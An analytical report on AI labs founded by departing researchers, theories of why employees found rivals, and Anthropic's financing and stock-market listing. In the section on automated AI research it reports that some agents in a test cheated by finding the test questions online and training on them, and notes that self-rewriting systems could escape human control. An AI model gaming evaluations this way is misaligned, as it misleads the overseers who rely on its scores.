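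In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its situation and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make actions followed by high rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats. The agent thus produces its own training data, which improves as the agent does. For instance, a Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

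Large labs already use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to a model that has first learned from human text, and the reward often comes from people's ratings. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on the measured effects of an agent's actions. A tutoring agent could learn from its students' exam results, and an agent that designs materials could learn from tests of the materials' strength. The user would choose the goal and give feedback that adjusts how the system combines such measurements. Agents would also keep learning over months or years.

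Ineffable's plan is stricter. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, with no human data. They cite as a precedent AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games. They report that dropping human games raised the program's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength.

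That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because DeepMind had also improved the program in other ways. A version called AlphaGo Master, which used the improved learning method but started from human games, reached about 4,860, so most of the gain probably came from the other improvements. Still, AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89 of 100 games, so human data was unnecessary in Go and may have been a handicap.

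It is much less clear that the same is true outside games. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended real problems. Their main example of recent success, DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, generated 100 million proofs of its own, but only after training on about 100,000 based on human work.

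Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab. Its founders think the world is far more complex than any simulator, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. This is a problem for Ineffable if its agent will learn mainly in a simulated world, as Huang and Lin suggest with the phrase "a world built to teach it".

Ineffable will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which it rents from Google, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Junhyuk Oh, another DeepMind veteran, will run its reinforcement learning. Kahn notes that in 2025 Oh was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Ineffable may therefore try to automate part of its own research.

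### Predicting states of the world

LeCun founded Meta's AI research lab in 2013 and left the company in November 2025. He argued that concentrating on language models would lead Meta and its rivals to a dead end. He was also unhappy with his place at Meta, which had put Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder of a data-labelling company, in charge of its AI work. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he told the Financial Times in January 2026.

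LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris. He is its executive chairman, and its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who also led Nabla, a French company that makes software for doctors. Several of the other leaders came from Meta, including Michael Rabbat, who runs the work on world models.

One way to build a world model is to train it to generate the next frames of a video. LeCun thinks this wastes most of the model's capacity on details that don't matter and that it will get wrong anyway. In a film of a car driving down a tree-lined street, the car's path is fairly predictable, but the model also has to draw every leaf, and nobody can predict how each one will move.

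His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works like this:

1. A network called an encoder turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers that describes it. This list is called an embedding, written f(x).
2. A second encoder, f′, turns the hidden part, y, into an embedding of its own.
3. A third network, the predictor g, tries to work out the second embedding from the first. It also receives z, which specifies what is missing.
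4. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the real embedding, |g(f(x), z) − f′(y)|.

Because the model never has to reproduce the pixels, the encoders can omit the leaves and keep the car. But they could also give every video the same embedding, which would make prediction perfect but leave the embeddings with no information about the videos. A common way to prevent this is to make f′ a slowly updated average of past versions of f instead of training it directly on the prediction error.

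The strongest test of the idea comes from Meta, where LeCun and his colleagues released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video, then trained a version of it on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how a robot arm's movements change a scene. To carry out a task, the system encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the one that should bring the scene closest to the goal, and plans again. In labs that were not in its training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. It took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video.

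This is good evidence that JEPA can be more efficient than generating video for simple planning, but weak evidence that it can lead to general intelligence, because moving a cup is much easier than the programming and mathematics that language models already do. AMI does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years. It plans to develop its models with companies in manufacturing, medicine and robotics, and its first partner is Nabla.

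### AI that does AI research

Much of an AI researcher's work is a repeated cycle of thinking of a change to how a model is trained, writing the code, running a small experiment, and keeping the change if it improves the scores. Agents based on language models can now do much of this themselves. If they find a way to train a better model, that model can run the next round of experiments, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

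Mirendil's founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, met at Google in 2019, moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025. According to their investor Kleiner Perkins, Neyshabur co-led an Anthropic team that aimed to build an AI scientist, and Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for AI research.

Mirendil's founders complain that large labs are developing self-improving AI but keeping it for themselves. The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026, while Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its tools to build competing services. Matt Bornstein of Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led Mirendil's first funding round, called the labs "rational economic actors" for this and argued that only an independent company would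 sell the technology. Neyshabur describes the aim as "AI for AI for science". For example, a biology lab with no machine-learning specialists could use Mirendil's system to build a model that predicts a person's risk of Alzheimer's.

In October 2026 Mirendil disclosed that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a language model, Mirendil-Base, from scratch in three and a half months. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the agents wrote more than 99% of the code. Computing for the small experiments, the final run and the agents cost less than $10 million in total.

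The staff is remarkably small, given that 14 people wrote Meta's LLaMA paper. The low cost is less notable, since the largest LLaMA model took only about $2 million of chip time in 2023. If Mirendil's account is right, agents can now handle nearly all the programming in a modest training run. Mirendil-Base would show that agents are also good at research only if it matched models that ordinary teams have trained for similar sums.

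Mirendil also depends on the companies it wants to challenge. Its platform, Lor, runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside open models and its own. Unless Mirendil has negotiated special terms, OpenAI and Anthropic could object to what its customers build.

Recursive Superintelligence, another company in this group, is named after recursive self-improvement. One of its founders, Tim Rocktäschel, led a team at Google DeepMind that studied open-endedness, the ability of a system to keep producing things that are both new and useful. In 2023 he and four colleagues built Promptbreeder, which evolves the instructions people give to a language model by creating variations, testing them and keeping the best. It also evolves the instructions it uses to create those variations, so it gradually gets better at improving instructions. Promptbreeder scored 84% on a set of school mathematics problems,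 compared with 80% for the best earlier automated method. It never changed the model itself, which would be the hard part of recursive self-improvement.

Jerry Tworek, who helped create OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation. He said he wanted to "explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". He is interested in automating research and in continual learning, which SSI is also rumoured to be working on.

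One measure of how much agents can already contribute is a March test, described in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026), that gave agents ten hours and one chip to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The best agent's models scored 23.2%, about three times the score of the raw models, while versions refined by human teams scored 51.1%. The human teams had far more time and computing power, so the test probably understates what the agents could do. Scores were also rising quickly, since an agent released the previous September had scored 9.9%, and the agents available now are much stronger.

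Some of the agents cheated by finding the test questions online and training the models on them. This is a serious problem for automated research, because a system that keeps whatever raises the score will also keep tricks like this one. Human researchers can catch them when there are a few experiments to check, but it gets harder when there are thousands.

The Next Web notes that Anthropic has described recursive self-improvement as a potential danger, since a system that rewrites itself could escape human control. Mirendil's founders, however, think people can supervise the process, which they call the "shortest path" to faster science.

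### AI that runs scientific experiments

Liam Fedus, who led OpenAI's work on refining models after their initial training, left in March 2025 and founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a materials scientist at Google DeepMind. Fedus had studied physics and said he was keen to apply AI to it. They argue that a model cannot become a good scientist just by reading. Published measurements are often unreliable, and scientists seldom publish failed experiments, which a model could learn a lot from. Periodic is therefore building laboratories where robots mix and heat powders to make new materials. The AI proposes a recipe, the robots try it, instruments measure the product, and the AI learns from the result. One goal is a superconductor (a material that carries electricity without loss) that works at higher temperatures than existing ones.

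Cubuk helped to test the idea before he left Google. In 2023, he and researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the laboratory had made no new materials. They said the software had misread the measurements and many of the products were known compounds. The robots could run experiments without people, but an AI that misreads its results will learn the wrong lessons from them, however many experiments it runs.

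Discovery Loop plans a similar cycle but starts with experiments that need only computers. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le announced it in August 2026, the same day Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported wider changes in Google's AI leadership. Dean had been at Google for 27 years, and there is no sign of a quarrel. Sundar Pichai wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Dean wanted "to try something new". Dean told Wired that the idea had come together only in the preceding weeks. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, he had hinted at his reasons in a graduation speech in June, when he said that one of the beauties of software is that small groups can build things with enormous impact.

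Discovery Loop's agents are meant to propose experiments, run thousands of them at once, study the results and try again. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they will start with the company's own machine learning and work on better medicines and cheaper solar energy later. For now, Discovery Loop is doing much the same thing as Mirendil. Starting with machine learning makes sense because an experiment on a small AI model can finish in minutes or hours, while the Berkeley robots got through about three materials a day and testing a medicine in people takes years.

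In December, Dean wrote that Discovery Loop had run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops" and was "at least 10x as productive per person as what we have seen elsewhere". If this were true of research in general, its 43 employees would do the work of at least 430 people elsewhere.

The claim is hard to assess because Dean attributes it only to "various metrics" and does not name the organisations he is comparing. The figure of 5,000 loops also doesn't measure how many improvements the agents found. Some advantage is likely, since the team is unusually able and has no old code to maintain. But people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, collected two estimates by AI users of their own productivity gains, one of about twofold and the other, from Anthropic, of about fourfold. Both came with advice to treat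 them with great caution. Anthropic had also found that its staff were producing eight times as much code, so a company can honestly report a very large number if it counts lines of code instead of research results.

### Three other departures

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind and founded Reflection AI in 2024. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo with David Silver. Like Silver, they rely on reinforcement learning, but they apply it to language models. In October 2025 they raised $2 billion to build open-weight models that could compete with China's.

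Humans& (pronounced "humans and") has founders from Anthropic, xAI, Google and Stanford. They want AI that helps groups of people work together, which would require it to remember what each person knows and wants. One of them, Andi Peng, told The New York Times that Anthropic liked to highlight how long its models could work alone, and that this "was never my motivation".

Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at Cohere, started Adaption Labs with a colleague, Sudip Roy, and raised $50 million. Hooker told Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, that building bigger models was bringing diminishing returns. Adaption wants a model to adjust to each task as it answers, without changing its main parameters. One method is to train small add-ons for particular kinds of work and let the model choose among them. Thinking Machines' customers already train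 such add-ons, so the new part would be choosing them automatically. Another method is to change the model's probabilities for the next word. Hooker's argument about scaling, like Sutskever's, looks less urgent now that the large labs have kept improving their models.

### Do large labs really neglect these ideas?

The obvious objection is that large labs are already working on nearly all of this, with far more computing power.

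| Idea | Related work at large labs | What the founders think is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | Reasoning models, which labs train partly by reinforcement learning | Independence from human data |
| Abstract world models | V-JEPA 2 at Meta; Genie, a Google DeepMind model that generates worlds a user can explore | A commitment to predicting states instead of pixels |
| Automated AI research | AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer code; Anthropic's internal platform | Access for outsiders |
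| Automated experiments | DeepMind's research on proteins and materials | Large amounts of new data from physical laboratories |

The objection is strongest for automated AI research. Large labs have a strong reason to pursue it because it could speed up all their other work, and they have had some success. METR (2026) lists AlphaEvolve's faster code for AI chips as one example. Mirendil can offer customers something the large labs won't sell, but it is hard to see why its own research would advance faster than theirs.

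Silver and LeCun have a better case. A large lab may work on an unusual idea without committing to it, giving the project a few researchers and some spare chips while most of its computing power goes to language models and the customers who pay for them. Silver and Sutton write that the field largely abandoned learning from experience once language models proved more general. LeCun's work at Meta had to compete with the company's own language models. Tworek, too, has said that competition pushes the large labs towards the same approach. There is a precedent for small labs that commit to a neglected idea. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI was the first to build ever-larger language models with it.

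Events since 2025 have weakened part of Silver's argument. He and Sutton wrote that progress from human data was slowing and that such data could not contain new theorems. Systems that start from human text have since proved new theorems, partly because labs trained them with much more reinforcement learning. Silver therefore seems to have been right about the value of experience, but he may be wrong about the need to start without human data.

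Even a founder whose idea is right may not keep the lead for long. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the training method secret, yet the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If Ineffable or AMI produced a breakthrough, Google or Meta could probably work out the method and train a larger version. Google is also well placed to benefit if the new labs succeed on their own. It has invested in Discovery Loop and Mirendil, and provides computing power to both and to Ineffable.

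## Which reasons for leaving recur, and how far can they be believed?

Most founders of new AI labs say they left to pursue a research idea. Around the time they started their companies, none of the founders compared below said they distrusted their old lab's leaders or mentioned money. Four later criticised those leaders, two under oath. The early statements are fairly reliable about what the founders wanted to build, but they can't be relied on to reveal any other reasons for leaving.

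### Twelve foundings compared

The table uses one public statement per company, in which a founder or the company gave a reason for leaving or described what the company was for. The rule is to take the statement closest to the founding and ignore what the old employer, investors or journalists said about the founders' motives. Each row then lists every category that the statement mentions, without guessing at what lay behind it. The five categories are:

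- **Safety:** the dangers of AI, or how the parent lab handled them
- **Distrust of leadership:** the honesty or judgment of the people in charge
- **Research direction:** what to build and how, including products
- **Openness or location:** who should have access to AI, or where companies should build it
- **Ownership and money:** shares, pay or the chance to raise capital

| Company | Statement | Reasons given | Added by a founder later |
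|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Launch, mid-2021 | Safety; research direction | Distrust (2025) |
| Character.AI | Shazeer on big companies' fear for their brands, 2023 | Research direction | |
| Mistral | Memo to investors, June 2023 | Openness or location | |
| Sakana AI | Jones on Google's bureaucracy, 2023 | None of the five | Research direction (2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Launch, June 2024 | Safety; research direction | Distrust (2025) |
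| Thinking Machines | Launch, February 2025 | Openness; research direction | Distrust (2026) |
| Periodic Labs | Fedus on applying AI to physics, March 2025 | Research direction | |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Silver and Sutton's paper, April 2025 | Research direction | |
| AMI Labs | LeCun on leaving Meta, November 2025 | Research direction | Distrust (2026) |
| Core Automation | Tworek on leaving OpenAI, January 2026 | Research direction | |
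| Mirendil | Founders on labs keeping self-improving AI to themselves, 2026 | Openness | |
| Discovery Loop | Launch, August 2026 | Research direction | |

Nine of the twelve mention research direction, three mention openness or location, and two mention safety. Research direction is a broad category that covers both Yann LeCun, who thought Meta was heading for a dead end, and Liam Fedus, who wanted to work on physics and had no complaint about OpenAI.

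The reasons recorded also depend on which statement is used. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) contrasts Anthropic's description of itself with that of OpenAI, which called itself a "research and deployment" company. Anyone coding from the notice OpenAI published five months earlier would record only research direction, not safety. Former employees who spoke to Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) gave safety and distrust as the main reasons, and some added personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

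### What economists say about employees who found rivals

Economists have proposed three main explanations for similar departures in many industries. An employee may make a valuable discovery and keep it secret because the employer cannot credibly promise a fair reward. The employer may know about an idea but pass it up, perhaps because it would take sales from existing products. Or employees may learn how to compete by working at a successful company, then start their own.

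*Entrepreneurial Spawning* (Gompers, Lerner and Sharfstein, 2003) compares two explanations of where the founders of American venture-backed start-ups come from. One is that large bureaucracies frustrate employees who have ideas. The other is that some companies teach employees how to start businesses and introduce them to investors. The companies that produced the most founders had often received venture capital themselves, which favours the second explanation.

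Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, thought these theories missed something common in company histories. Senior people disagreed about strategy, lost the argument and left. In their model, a company must choose a strategy, x, without knowing the best one, θ. The company's value is

v = A − (θ − x)²

where A is the most it could be worth. Each manager gets imperfect evidence about θ over time and forms a best guess. The company's strategy is a weighted average of these guesses, with more weight for more influential managers. If a manager's guess differs from the company's strategy by Δ, the manager thinks the company is giving up Δ² in value. The manager leaves as soon as

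Δ² ≥ k

where k is the cost of starting a new company.

Suppose a manager thinks the best strategy is 10 and the company chooses 6. The gap is 4, so the manager thinks the loss from this mistake is 16, the square of the gap. The manager will stay if starting a company costs 20 but leave if it costs 15. More influence could also persuade the manager to stay, because it would move the company's strategy closer to 10.

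The model has to explain why the disagreement lasts. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) had pointed out that rational colleagues who talk to each other should end up agreeing. The later paper explains the lasting disagreement by assuming that one manager has better information than the others realise. The others weigh everyone's evidence equally, so they give this manager's too little weight. The person who leaves therefore tends to have the better ideas, but this result depends on that assumption. Other models produce similar departures by assuming that everyone is overconfident. A researcher's decision to quit to pursue an idea is therefore no evidence that the idea is good.

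Under this model, few people leave a very young company, because nobody has much evidence yet and their views are close. Departures increase as managers receive different evidence, then decline as everyone learns what works. They also increase after a takeover or the arrival of an outside chief executive, when existing managers tend to lose influence. Better companies produce more and better spinouts.

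Klepper and Thompson cite studies of cars, lasers, semiconductors and other industries that mostly found these patterns. In several of these industries, the rate of departures rose until the parent company was about 14 years old. But the economists designed the model to explain these findings, so the match is weaker evidence for it than a successful prediction would be. In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (2007), Klepper tested a theory of this kind on every American carmaker that started between 1895 and 1966. He attributed Detroit's dominance to four successful early companies and the spinouts they produced there.

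### Fairchild Semiconductor

Fairchild Semiconductor is the best-known example. In 1957 eight employees left William Shockley's semiconductor laboratory after disputes about silicon transistors and his management. They founded Fairchild with money from a defence contractor, which later bought the company. Fairchild co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, and eventually produced 24 spinouts.

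Two groups left Fairchild in 1961 to found Amelco and Signetics because Gordon Moore, Fairchild's head of research, did not see the full potential of integrated circuits. Charles Sporck, the head of production, left for National Semiconductor in 1967, frustrated by a lack of recognition and small stock options. A year later Moore and Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild, left to found Intel. They had clashed with the distant parent company, and Fairchild was failing to turn its research into products. Jerry Sanders, the head of marketing, founded AMD in 1969 after falling out with a new boss from Motorola.

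The 1961 departures are the clearest examples of disagreement about technology. The later ones also involved pay, recognition and control. Klepper and Thompson took these explanations from company histories and the founders' accounts, so their evidence has some of the same weaknesses as statements by AI founders.

### How well the model fits AI labs

LeCun's departure from Meta fits the model closely. He and the company's leaders drew different conclusions about language models, and he left after Meta hired Alexandr Wang from outside to lead its AI work. Amodei's reported conditions for staying at OpenAI also fit. Whether he wanted a safety veto or direct access to the board, he would have gained more influence over the company's strategy.

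Some founders wanted to continue an older approach or practice. Thompson and Chen point out in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that many spinouts have continued with ideas their parent companies were abandoning. David Silver returned to learning without human data after most of the field had turned to language models. Arthur Mensch wanted to keep publishing research when the leading labs were becoming secretive.

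Distrust is harder to fit into Klepper and Thompson's model because they assume that managers tell one another honestly what they believe. Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all complained that Altman had not been honest. Klepper and Thompson also assume that everyone shares the same goal and disagrees only about how to reach it, but Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI's leaders partly about how much risk to accept and who should control very powerful AI. More evidence about which strategy worked best would not necessarily have settled those disagreements.

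Some founders left without a rival plan. Murati said only that she wanted time for her own exploration, and she announced Thinking Machines five months later. Jeff Dean said the idea for Discovery Loop had come together in the weeks before its launch. Neither account resembles the long, losing argument that Klepper and Thompson describe.

The model can explain part of the effect of abundant capital, which lowers k, so that a smaller disagreement is enough to make someone leave. In 2025 and 2026 people left Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind at about the same time, although the labs were roughly five, ten and fifteen years old. If departures depended mainly on how long colleagues had worked together, they should have been more spread out. Abundant capital is a better explanation. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* calculates that in two quarters the new labs raised nearly five times as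 much as OpenAI and Anthropic together had raised before ChatGPT.

But the model leaves out ownership. It compares the value of the old company with that of a new one, as though the manager would own the same share of both. A senior researcher may own a tiny fraction of Google but a fifth of a start-up, and could become much richer by leaving even if Google's strategy were perfect. Investors are also paying for experience, whether or not the founder disagreed with the old employer. TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026) reports that investors value founders who have seen first-hand what works at scale.

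### Why stated reasons can mislead

Founders tailor the reasons they give to their audience. A concern about safety can attract idealistic researchers but worry shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic's prospectus downplays both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound as normal as possible. Anthropic changed its emphasis more than its message, since the prospectus does warn, as Nolan notes, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

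A stated reason can also be true but incomplete. When Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, she said the role was harming her health and she wanted a more focused job. Within days, The Information reported that her next job would be at OpenAI, working on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Her explanation is compatible with that job, but nobody could have inferred the job from it.

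Parent labs have their own interests, which can affect how they describe departures. Google invested in Dean's company, so it had reason to describe his departure warmly, and Axios reported that Meta planned a partnership with LeCun's. OpenAI, by contrast, argued that Elon Musk had sued mainly to undermine a rival to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

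Looking only at founders also gives a biased sample of the reasons people leave. A researcher who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to start a company that builds it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026 and joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day of its stock-market listing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Neither would appear in a table of new labs. Investors are also more likely to back founders who present a promising technical idea than founders who complain about a former boss, so founders would talk mostly about research even if people generally left labs for other reasons.

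Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who together led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, left in the same week in May 2024. Sutskever, who was about to start a company, praised OpenAI. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and he soon joined Anthropic.

### Stronger evidence

The most useful documents date from before the founder had a company to promote. Amodei's 2017 email about an arms race is good evidence, as is Silver's case for learning from experience, which he published nine months before he left DeepMind. But private records can support conflicting stories. Both sides in Musk's lawsuit used the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Improve the News' *Sutskever, Nadella Testify at OpenAI Trial*.

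Remarks to colleagues at the time are valuable too, although the public usually learns of them from someone else's memory. Fortune (2025), citing the journalist Karen Hao, reports that in 2023 Murati told staff she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Sutskever reportedly said that Altman should not have his finger on the button. Both were still senior executives at OpenAI, so neither was trying to sell a competing product.

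Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, and opposing lawyers can challenge what they say. Their testimony is most convincing when it doesn't help them. Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed his accusations against Altman but also said he had backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati criticised both sides, saying that Altman had "undermined" her and that Musk had created chaos. Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The testimony makes it very likely that Sutskever and Murati distrusted Altman, but it is weaker evidence that distrust made them leave, because the case was about how OpenAI had changed.

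People's actions are better evidence of conviction when they require a sacrifice. Amodei's team delayed OpenAI's deal with Microsoft because of its fears about GPT-3. Singh (2026) recounts in *Anthropic* that the company kept its first chatbot private in the summer of 2022, partly for fear of starting a race. Leaving a lab also requires a sacrifice, but a smaller one than it used to. Anthropic's founders started with $124 million, a very large first investment in 2021, while Dean's company raised $1.2 billion. A well-known researcher who leaves today gives up less security, so the departure is weaker evidence of conviction.

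Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. His departure did not produce a lab, but he refused to sign OpenAI's promise not to disparage the company, and he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares, but he did not know it would when he refused.

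## How did Anthropic pay for a rival to OpenAI?

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic raised $141 billion as a private company. It raised another $117.6 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Much of the early money came from people who feared what AI might do. Later money came mostly from large investment funds and from cloud and chip companies, which Anthropic also pays for compute. The founders' combined stake has shrunk to about 9%, but they still control most shareholder votes through special shares.

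### From worried donors to investment funds

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on threats to human survival, led Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major donor to AI safety research, also invested. Both investors shared the concern about AI's dangers that had partly led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Main purpose |
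|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Not published | Jaan Tallinn | Research and prototypes |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Not published | Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX | Computing for safety experiments on large models |
| May 2023 | $450 million | about $4 billion | Spark Capital | Products and safety research |
| 2023 to 2024 | $8 billion | Not published | Amazon | Training and selling Claude |
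| 2023 to 2025 | $3 billion | Not published | Google | Training and selling Claude |
| Early 2024 | $750 million | about $18 billion | Menlo Ventures | Growth |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | Compute, research and expansion abroad |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Iconiq, Fidelity, Lightspeed | Capacity for business customers |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | Research, products and infrastructure |
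| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Research and compute |
| November 2026 | $117.6 billion | about $1.5 trillion | Stock-market listing | Compute and general business |

FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, supplied $500 million of the 2022 round. It collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of stealing customers' money. FTX's bankruptcy administrators had to sell its investments to repay customers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts FTX's stake at roughly 8% and the proceeds of its 2024 sale at $884 million. That sum was for about two-thirds of the shares, and the administrators sold the rest for about $450 million a few months later. In total they received more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, but they sold very early. Later rounds would have diluted the stake, but even 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30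 billion at the listing price.

Investors in the later rounds could look at Anthropic's revenue, which rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The estimated cost of building AGI in the founding plan was about $10 billion, and Anthropic raised more than that in September 2025 alone.

### Investors who are also suppliers

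In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider. Similarly, in November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest a combined $15 billion at most, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Some of the money these companies invest therefore returns to them as sales.

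*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists all three companies as shareholders in Anthropic, suppliers of its computing, sellers of Claude and developers of competing models.

Anthropic has promised to pay these companies far more than they have invested in it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum payments at $276.2 billion, of which Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it can leave the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. The contracts end between 2033 and 2036, so the minimums average roughly $35 billion a year.

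Other deals are less binding. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at $895.4 billion.

The chip company Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the interest is normally 9% a year and that Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. At that rate, if Anthropic put off $1 billion of rent for four years, it would owe about $1.43 billion.

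Anthropic's suppliers provide it with scarce chips, money and a way to reach customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). In return, the suppliers get a huge customer, fees on sales of Claude and a share of any rise in Anthropic's value. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026. Google and Amazon also gain a leading lab as a user of the chips they design as alternatives to Nvidia's.

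Critics of such deals worry that suppliers are paying for their own sales, which makes demand for AI look stronger than it is. That was a serious concern in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A year later, Zinner reports, these costs had fallen to 55% of revenue, so in principle customers' payments could cover them. Amazon's $18 billion investment is only about a sixth of the minimum Anthropic owes it.

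The larger danger now is that Anthropic and its suppliers lose money at the same time. If sales of Claude stalled, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments, while its suppliers would hold shares of falling value in a customer that might not be able to pay them. Anthropic might also lose financing when it needed it most. Google has promised up to $20 billion more, but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon's further $15 billion depends on how much computing capacity comes into use.

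Outsiders have trouble tracing Anthropic's links with its partners. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the partners' own filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

Competition authorities have looked at the earlier deals. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to hand over information about their partnerships. It asked why they had made the deals, what influence the investors had gained and how the deals affected competition for chips and other resources. In a report a year later, its staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers and for other start-ups to get computing power. They did not accuse any company of breaking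 the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic amounted to mergers, and decided in 2024 that it had no grounds to investigate either further. After winning a case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked a judge to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but it dropped that request in March 2025.

### The arithmetic of the listing

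Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November and offered 980 million of them, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Of those shares, 956.4 million were new and raised $79.4 billion for the company. Existing shareholders sold the other 23.6 million and kept the proceeds.

The banks running the sale also used their full option to buy another 147 million new shares, worth $12.2 billion. When the offering closed two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported a final total of $93.5 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately at the same price. All seven make chips or rent out computing power, so even the listing was partly circular. Anthropic's own proceeds came to $117.6 billion before fees.

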